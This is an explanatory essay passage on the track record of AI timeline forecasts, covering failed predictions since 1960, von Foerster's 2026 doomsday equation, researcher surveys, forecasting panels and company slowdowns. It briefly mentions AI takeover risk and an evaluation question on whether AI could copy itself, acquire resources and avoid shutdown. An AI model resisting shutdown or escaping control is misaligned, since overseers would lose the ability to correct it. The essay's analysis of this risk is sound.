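| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | Not by 1980, or by 2026 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | An explosive development of science around 1978 | Did not happen |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" within a generation | Not by the 1990s |
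| I. J. Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take 10 years | Not by 2004 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | A $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain by 2030 | Early, by his own measure |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Kevin Warwick | 1997 | Machines dominating the Earth by 2050 | Still open |

Good's expected date moved later over time. In 1959 he thought the wait would be about 20 years, and in 1970 about 24, although he was describing slightly different machines. He offered his 1978 date only "for what it is worth".

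Critics usually date the forecast by Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, to 1965, when he reprinted his 1960 essay in a book. Muehlhauser notes that Simon was less extreme than the famous sentence suggests. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest relative advantage, such as handling rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. His forecast of what machines would be able to do was still wrong, but his list of surviving jobs has held up well. Construction and repair are still among the least automated parts of industry.

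Some of the worst predictions may not be genuine. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky, a founder of AI, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Moravec, a roboticist, was right about hardware. In *Mind Children* he estimated that matching a brain would take ten trillion calculations a second, and by 2017 graphics cards costing under $1,000 could do about that many. That didn't make machines think like people, because computing power was only part of what was missing. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made the only forecast in the table that is unresolved and falls due within the next five years. Noahpinion gives his window as 2005 to 2030, which includes most of the dates that people now call imminent, such as the AI Futures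 Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Public statements also made the field look more optimistic than it was. A 1972 poll reported by Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts noted that almost three-quarters of these answers had not yet proved wrong. The 50 years ran out in 2022, so now only the answers of more than 50 years, about two-fifths of the total, have not proved wrong. The respondents also split roughly evenly over whether a takeover by AI was a negligible or a substantial risk, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.

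### The population equation

The most instructive failed prediction was about human population growth. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They argued that populations of most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, but that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population can improve its living conditions and grow faster.

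Suppose the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population *N*. Then

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*²,

and the solution is

*N* = *C* / (*t*₀ − *t*),

where *C* and *a* are constants and *t*₀ is the date at which *N* becomes infinite. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* gives this simplified form of the equation. Each doubling takes half the time that remains, as with Solomonoff's self-improving computers. Von Foerster and his colleagues allowed the exponent to vary slightly and fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained

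*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

with a typical error of 7%. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so naming a day was showmanship. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported at the time that he didn't really expect an infinite population.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
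|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The formula did well for more than thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts, as the historian Alan MacEachern notes in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. It then fell behind the formula's predictions, and the United Nations now expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

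The feedback stopped because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space. The world's birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended cutting it by about half, although they thought this would need a deliberate system of control.

The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate long before it was visible in the total population. The formula required annual growth to rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1994, but actual growth peaked in the 1960s and had fallen below the required rate by the mid-1970s. The total population stayed above the formula's prediction for almost twenty more years only because it had earlier grown faster than the formula required. For AI, the equivalent warning would be doubling times that stopped getting shorter while capabilities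 were still rising impressively.

The equation would have failed even if families had stayed large, because children take many years to grow up and have children of their own. Ord's point about generation times in AI applies here too. The equation required the population to grow about 4% a year by 2002, a rate few countries have ever sustained, and 10% a year by 2017.

The data also left the date uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?* fits the same kind of equation to newer data and finds that a doomsday around 2100 works reasonably well too. So although the population really had grown faster and faster for centuries, a good fit to that growth gave little support to the particular date.

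Feedback in AI could still work even though this feedback failed, because a different process would create the extra researchers. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that technological growth stopped accelerating when population growth slowed, because new wealth no longer produced more people to have ideas. AI could restore that step by turning money into researchers. If he is right, the failure of the population equation is a reason to check each step in the AI feedback separately, including the supply of chips and electricity that those researchers would need.

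### Armstrong and Sotala's study

The best-known attempt to judge AI forecasts as a group is *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each of those dates to a single year.

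The study tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first, that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, was false, since only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own life expectancy. The second, that they always say AI is about 20 years away, had weak support. About a third of the predictions the study classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did a similar share of the rest. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

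Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but nobody gets that practice at predicting the first human-level AI. They added that steady work is easier to predict than new insights. Their example was the Riemann Hypothesis, because nobody could predict when it would be solved. The proof of the hypothesis reported in November 2026 came without much warning.

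Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, rested on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column they had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or argument. As a result, Good and Moravec each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public. By then the pair had repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

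Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists choose that work. Each group is small, and the predictions are far from independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

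### Forecasts that were too slow

Progress on particular tests, though, has often come sooner than forecast. In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

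In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model had scored about 7%. Professional forecasters expected a score of about 13% by mid-2022, but a Google model scored 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The specialists gave it 8.6% on average, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

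These errors are better evidence about today's forecasters than Simon's or Good's, because the questions were precise and were settled within a few years. But they mostly concern mathematics and language, where AI has advanced fastest. Hinton was right to back the technology, but the timeline he predicted for radiologists was too short.

People can underestimate how well AI will score on tests and still overestimate what those scores will lead to. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field in which the first AI researchers believed that mastering chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Computers later mastered chess without revealing it. Someone surprised by the mathematics results should therefore expect more surprises on tests, but shouldn't predict an automated economy correspondingly sooner.

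### What a poor record implies

Past failures to predict when AI will arrive are a reason to distrust new predictions, but only a weak reason to expect AI to arrive later than predicted. Suppose people had said "in 20 years" every year since 1960, and AI arrived in 2030. Every forecast before 2010 would have been too early, and the 2010 forecast would have been right by luck. Nobody could have used the earlier failures to tell which forecast would be right.

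The decades without success are some evidence against success soon. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 66 years without success since Simon's 1960 forecast, the rule gives about a 7% chance that machines will become able to do all human work within the next five years. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else. But the rule doesn't account for the difference between Samuel's checkers program and an AI that writes most of a company's code. Current evidence can justify a much higher figure, or a lower one if it shows that something essential is still missing.

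Doubt about predicted dates can also become an excuse for doing nothing. In 1972 ten researchers, including Michie and the AI pioneer John McCarthy, met at Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. According to Powell (2023), they predicted risks but put off any response until the technology was more capable, saying it was too early to speculate, a claim she considers disingenuous. If nobody can reliably predict when human-level AI will arrive, a government has no more reason to expect thirty years to prepare than to expect three.

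## What surveys and forecasting panels show

Surveys can reach researchers who would never publish a prediction, so they avoid some of the bias in collections of famous forecasts. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, the group whose researcher Katja Grace found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's study. It has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, contains the newest results, but the researchers answered in December 2024.

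### Every task and every occupation

The surveys ask two questions about human-level AI. The first is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the second is when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both tell respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider when automation is feasible rather than when employers adopt it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the forecast dates from the first three rounds, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives those from the fourth.

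| Year of answers | Researchers | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

To get these dates, AI Impacts asks each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fits a curve through them and averages everyone's curves. The table shows only the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which hides a wide spread. In the 2023 survey, the average curve for all tasks reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so the same answers could support a headline about either year.

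Expected dates were not getting closer before 2023. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 that put even odds at around 2040 to 2050, but only for a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, put even odds at 2060. Then, between mid-2022 and the end of 2024, the AI Impacts date for machines being able to do all tasks moved 18 years closer.

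The form of the question can change the answers by as much as that shift. AI Impacts gives a random half of its respondents a probability and asks for the year, and gives the other half a year and asks for the probability. The table compares the 2023 results with those from two other ways of arriving at a date.

| What the 2023 survey asked | Years until even odds |
|---|---|
| All tasks: name the year for a given probability | 17 |
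| All tasks: name the probability for a given year | 34 |
| All tasks: both forms combined | 24 |
| Share of the way to human level covered so far in the respondent's own area, extrapolated | 19 |
| All occupations: both forms combined | 93 |

The first two rows show answers to two forms of the same question, yet one wait is twice as long as the other. People who see "50 years" in a question may take it as a hint that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts.

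The gap between tasks and occupations is even harder to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. A 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, says the occupations question also requires economic deployment. That would explain a delay of decades, but it contradicts the survey's instruction to think about feasibility.

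Grace and her colleagues say they don't know the reason. They point out that only the tasks question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question also follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured an especially difficult job may well choose a later date. The gap was 56 years in the latest round, the smallest so far but still too large for either 2042 or 2098 alone to count as the surveyed researchers' forecast.

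### What the 53% means

The 2023 survey presented the argument for a more than tenfold speed-up in technological progress and asked how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". About 300 of the 2,778 respondents answered. Articles about an intelligence explosion, such as Hastings-Woodhouse's, often cite the survey as showing that 53% of AI researchers think one is at least 50% likely.

People chose from bands of probability, and the median answer was "about even" (41% to 60%). At most half can have chosen a higher band, so the 53% must include people who answered "about even", some of whom may have meant 45%. More accurately, slightly over half gave the argument about an even chance or better, and the rest thought it unlikely.

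The question was also conditional on AI doing nearly all research, whenever that happens, so a respondent could think the argument very likely to be correct and still expect the explosion in 2090.

Two other questions asked what would happen after machines surpassed people at every task. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance that there would be AI vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Only the last of these figures changed between 2016 and 2023, rising from 50%, even though researchers came to expect human-level AI 14 years sooner.

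### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed far fewer people, 25 researchers, for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

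Twenty of them placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described similar steps towards it, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Company researchers also said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improvement. One PhD student said academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

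Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out false. Sceptics replied that the companies have to impress investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for an AI company. The interviews can't show how much of the split comes from better information and how much from incentives or who takes which job.

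The researchers disagreed most about what would happen once AI could do much of the work. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven raised compute as a possible limit, and five raised data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to try, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI. One company researcher thought human time would stop limiting progress once a model could judge its own answers. Another expected a gradual change, with no day when somebody "will try it and get it working".

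Field and colleagues also asked which events would change people's minds. More than a year later, some of the proposed milestones are close or may already have been reached.

| Milestone named in 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A time horizon of 40 hours | METR can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours |
| A tenfold uplift for AI researchers | Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic is about tenfold |
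| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | The reported Riemann proof has 17.4 million lines for a computer to check, but it is a proof, not working software |
| A new training method that AI proposes and verifies on a large model | OpenAI says people still decide which ideas to pursue and scale up |

The interviews are better evidence about people's reasons than about how common each view is. Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed. Field and colleagues found seven of them through papers on subjects such as self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations. People who work on self-improvement are probably more likely than other researchers to consider it important, so "20 out of 25" isn't an estimate for the whole field.

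### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence under a demanding definition, in which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median date for that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' answers together imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), so their date for even odds would be after 2050.

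The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is a much narrower achievement. But if an intelligence explosion follows automated research, that difference can't easily explain a gap of more than twenty years between the forecasts. The median expert must either expect automated research much later or expect no explosion soon after it.

These results need careful wording because panellists are predicting what the panel will say. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% chance that AI progress would match its "rapid" scenario by 2030. It corrected this after a critic objected, as a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* explains. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose that scenario. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could give the same answer, because they might expect 23% of their colleagues to choose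 "rapid".

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the 80% horizon.

| Group | Even odds of reaching eight hours | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

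The record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about three hours. Most of the growth the panel expected over eight months therefore appeared in less than three weeks. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The medians also don't show how strongly the experts disagree. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports an earlier question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The top quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance and the bottom quarter 30%. If the proofs reported this autumn hold up, AI did this about fourteen years before the deadline.

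### Metaculus and other recent polls

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and update them. Its median date for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a slightly later date, October 2032, for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 forecasters. The date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The "first general AI system" question is harder because it requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, while the "weakly general AI" question requires no robot.

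The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates in a survey for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This supports the view that current approaches are missing something, but a researcher could agree and still expect somebody to find it within two years.

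Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology site Cybernews asked 103 published AI researchers a similar question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52% thought artificial general intelligence needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. Because the sample is small and "current methods" can include more than scaling, the apparently large change from the AAAI result may not be real.

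Cybernews also asked about recursive self-improvement that needs little human involvement. About 26% said it already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. Since people still supervise AI research at the leading companies, many of those who said it already existed may have had a weaker kind of self-improvement in mind.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey Anthropic published on 16 October, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but 5% of American workers said this about their own jobs. Both groups could be partly right, because Anthropic's staff write a lot of code, which AI already writes well.

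All these polls closed before METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, so they can't show whether researchers in general reacted to it as strongly as the AI Futures Project did.

### Physical work

None of these surveys asked when machines could build and run the factories that make more machines. The closest evidence comes from AI Impacts' questions about particular jobs and tasks. In 2023, researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks, including folding laundry and assembling Lego from instructions, at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected wiring a house to take longer. They predicted later dates than in the 2016 survey for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

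Economic forecasts also give little support to the idea that a machine-built economy is imminent. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Even assuming rapid AI progress, only the AI industry specialists expected the economy to grow more than 4% a year. Binder's fully automated economy, by contrast, would double in about a year. The two results don't directly conflict, because the forecasters were not asked to assume that robots could do all physical work.

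### Who answers, and what they know

About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 took the survey, and about 10% took the latest one. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum summary of the 2023 results, worried that those who replied might differ from those who didn't, and suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and paying each $100.

Grace answers this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who start the survey finish it, so few people quit when they see the more dramatic questions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's forecast dates slightly earlier.

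A more serious gap is that frontier companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys. Portfolio notes that these companies' researchers are therefore probably under-represented. If they are as optimistic as Anthropic's staff and the company researchers in the interviews, including more of them would also make the forecast dates earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

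Survey answers can also be out of date by the time they are published. The average forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years closer in the about 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The researchers' answers published this September date from before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, when AI was probably still little help in AI research. They are good evidence of what the researchers thought at the end of 2024 but weak evidence of what they think now.

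Building AI and forecasting it are also different skills. Specialists have often underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, and superforecasters did no better on the mathematics questions. Grace says there is little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that need closer study. Someone who publishes conference papers may be well placed to judge whether a training method will work, but may know little about power plants, robot joints or how firms reorganise, and a forecast for every occupation depends on all of these.

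## Why the evidence has not settled the question

Forecasters have far more data than they did when AI Impacts began its surveys in 2016, yet their predicted dates still differ by decades, partly because they are predicting different events.

### Events that are hard to date

After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he feared people could lose control of the future within a year, and perhaps within three months. thezvi quotes his warning and a reply from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean that people will gradually lose influence. Two forecasters could therefore give the same date but be predicting different outcomes.

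The events also differ in how easy they are to confirm. If AI took over AI research, company records would show it, and a transformed economy would appear in national statistics. But there may be no way to identify the point after which human decisions could no longer change the outcome. Someone who predicted that this point would come in spring 2027 could still claim in 2028 to have been right, even if daily life had barely changed.

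### Small differences in acceleration

People who agree on which event they are forecasting can still get very different dates from nearly identical assumptions. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency during 2027, and each later doubling takes slightly more or less time than the one before. Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, and twenty about a million times.

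| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings take | Ten doublings done by | Twenty doublings done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 38 months | Mid-2039 | Early 2060 |
| The same | 36 months | End of 2036 | End of 2046 |
| 5% shorter | 34 months | End of 2034 | Late 2039 |
| 10% shorter | 33 months | Mid-2033 | Late 2035 |
| 20% shorter | 29 months | Mid-2031 | Late 2031 |

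If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, rather than 5%, the tenth doubling arrives a year and a half sooner and the twentieth about four years sooner. But the third arrives less than two months sooner, and no current measure of software efficiency is precise enough to detect that difference.

Nobody knows how many doublings superintelligence would require either. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the number matters a lot, because ten more would take about five years. If each takes 20% less time, ten more would take only about six months. This helps explain why people who expect rapid acceleration often expect superintelligence soon after a superhuman AI researcher.

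After METR's assessment, Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher about three years closer. Forecasts of accelerating growth are bound to shift a lot when the estimated acceleration changes, so a revision this large doesn't imply carelessness.

### Curves that fit equally well

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted later data. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best overall, with a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for other models. This is the pattern a single speed-up would produce. But several curves that keep getting steeper also did well on each of these measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

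The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a programming test in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused on training models for such conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

More data can settle some of these questions, but slowly. When METR introduced its time horizons in March 2025, it noted a possible speed-up from 2024 onwards, based on six data points. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that the next version of the data confirmed the speed-up. Horizons were doubling about every three and a half months instead of every seven, or growing about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The confirmation took about ten months, which is longer than the last ten doublings take in the bottom row of the table.

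### Benchmarks that run out

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while some of them fail it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Anyone who relied on MMLU would have concluded that AI almost stopped improving after 2023.

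METR's time horizons have a similar problem above 16 hours. Timing enough skilled people on month-long tasks could take longer than a company takes to release its next model.

### Who holds the data and what they could gain

AI companies hold the best evidence and decide how much of it to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. They have reason to exaggerate their progress to attract investors, but also to hide it to avoid regulation and keep competitors from learning what is possible.

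Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's prospectus had already listed a delay to its next large training run as a business risk. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a safety measure. The share price rose about 7% that day, although index funds also had to buy the stock then. Outsiders had never seen the original schedule, so they could not check the length of the delay. The blogger, though sceptical, still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

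Critics and safety groups have interests too. Naam asks readers of his newsletter to become paying subscribers, and Erdil and Besiroglu founded a company to automate work. The AI Futures Project called for a pause in the same post that presented its new forecasts. METR depends on AI companies for access to their models and data. These interests are a good reason to give more weight to claims that others can check, or that don't serve the interests of the person making them, but they don't make any of these people or groups wrong.

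### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning may also prevent the event it predicts. If governments and companies slow AI development because forecasters expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, and none happens, the forecasters may still have been right about what would have happened without the slowdown. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows development much.

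OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to slow down. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* explains that the company slowed the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs in August. In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has since moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

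These waits would matter more as AI development got faster. A 14-day wait would add about 15% to a three-month generation time, but nearly half to a one-month generation time. A compulsory 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, however good the AI became at research.

Warnings can also speed up development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself, even as it tries to set an example of caution.

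Forecasters could use a slowdown as an excuse for any failed prediction, so it matters whether the delay is much longer than the slowdown. If the pauses add up to four months, the forecast holds up well when a superhuman AI researcher arrives four months late, but the pauses explain very little of a five-year delay.

### Long debates that changed few minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that tested whether discussion can bring opposing forecasters closer together. Over several months, 169 experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments about threats to humanity. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

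The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed, and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group came much closer to the other's view.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

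Both groups thought very powerful AI was likely by 2100, and they disagreed more about the distant future than about the next few years. The institute traced much of the dispute to general views of how the world works. Sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and wanted strong evidence for predictions of an unprecedented disaster, while the concerned group focused more on what might happen once something more intelligent than people existed.

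These studies were about catastrophe, so they don't directly measure disagreement about an intelligence explosion. But reactions to METR's assessment followed a similar pattern. People who already expected an explosion now predicted it would come sooner, while Naam accepted that Anthropic had accelerated but attributed much of the acceleration to catching up.

### Fourteen measures of automated research

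An indicator is good if the competing views predict different results for it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 measures and rated how commercially sensitive each would be. The last column of the table gives a judgment of how well six of them would help settle this dispute.

| Measure | Commercial sensitivity | Would it separate the views? |
|---|---|---|
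| Scores on AI research tasks | Low | Poorly, since nearly everyone expects them to rise |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Low | Poorly, since people misjudge it |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Low to moderate | Well, if companies also report their research staff and compute |
| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Partly, by showing which tasks AI can't take over |
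| Number of researchers and their performance | Moderate to high | Poorly, since staff may grow until automation is almost complete |
| AI's part in major decisions | High | Well on whether people still direct the research, poorly on its speed |

The two measures easiest for companies to publish are among the least informative. OpenAI acknowledges that its own data on faster coding and experiments are similarly easy to collect but hard to interpret. As AI takes over more tasks, researchers spend more time on the ones it does worst, which become the bottlenecks.

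Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. This would protect trade secrets, but a total could hide whether the leading company was accelerating or a weaker one was catching up.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining loss, a measure that companies usually keep secret. Also called log-perplexity, it measures how badly a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over many such predictions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text.

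GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which abilities they will be. He wants companies to agree on limits that none will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

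In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate but nearly three years at the old one.

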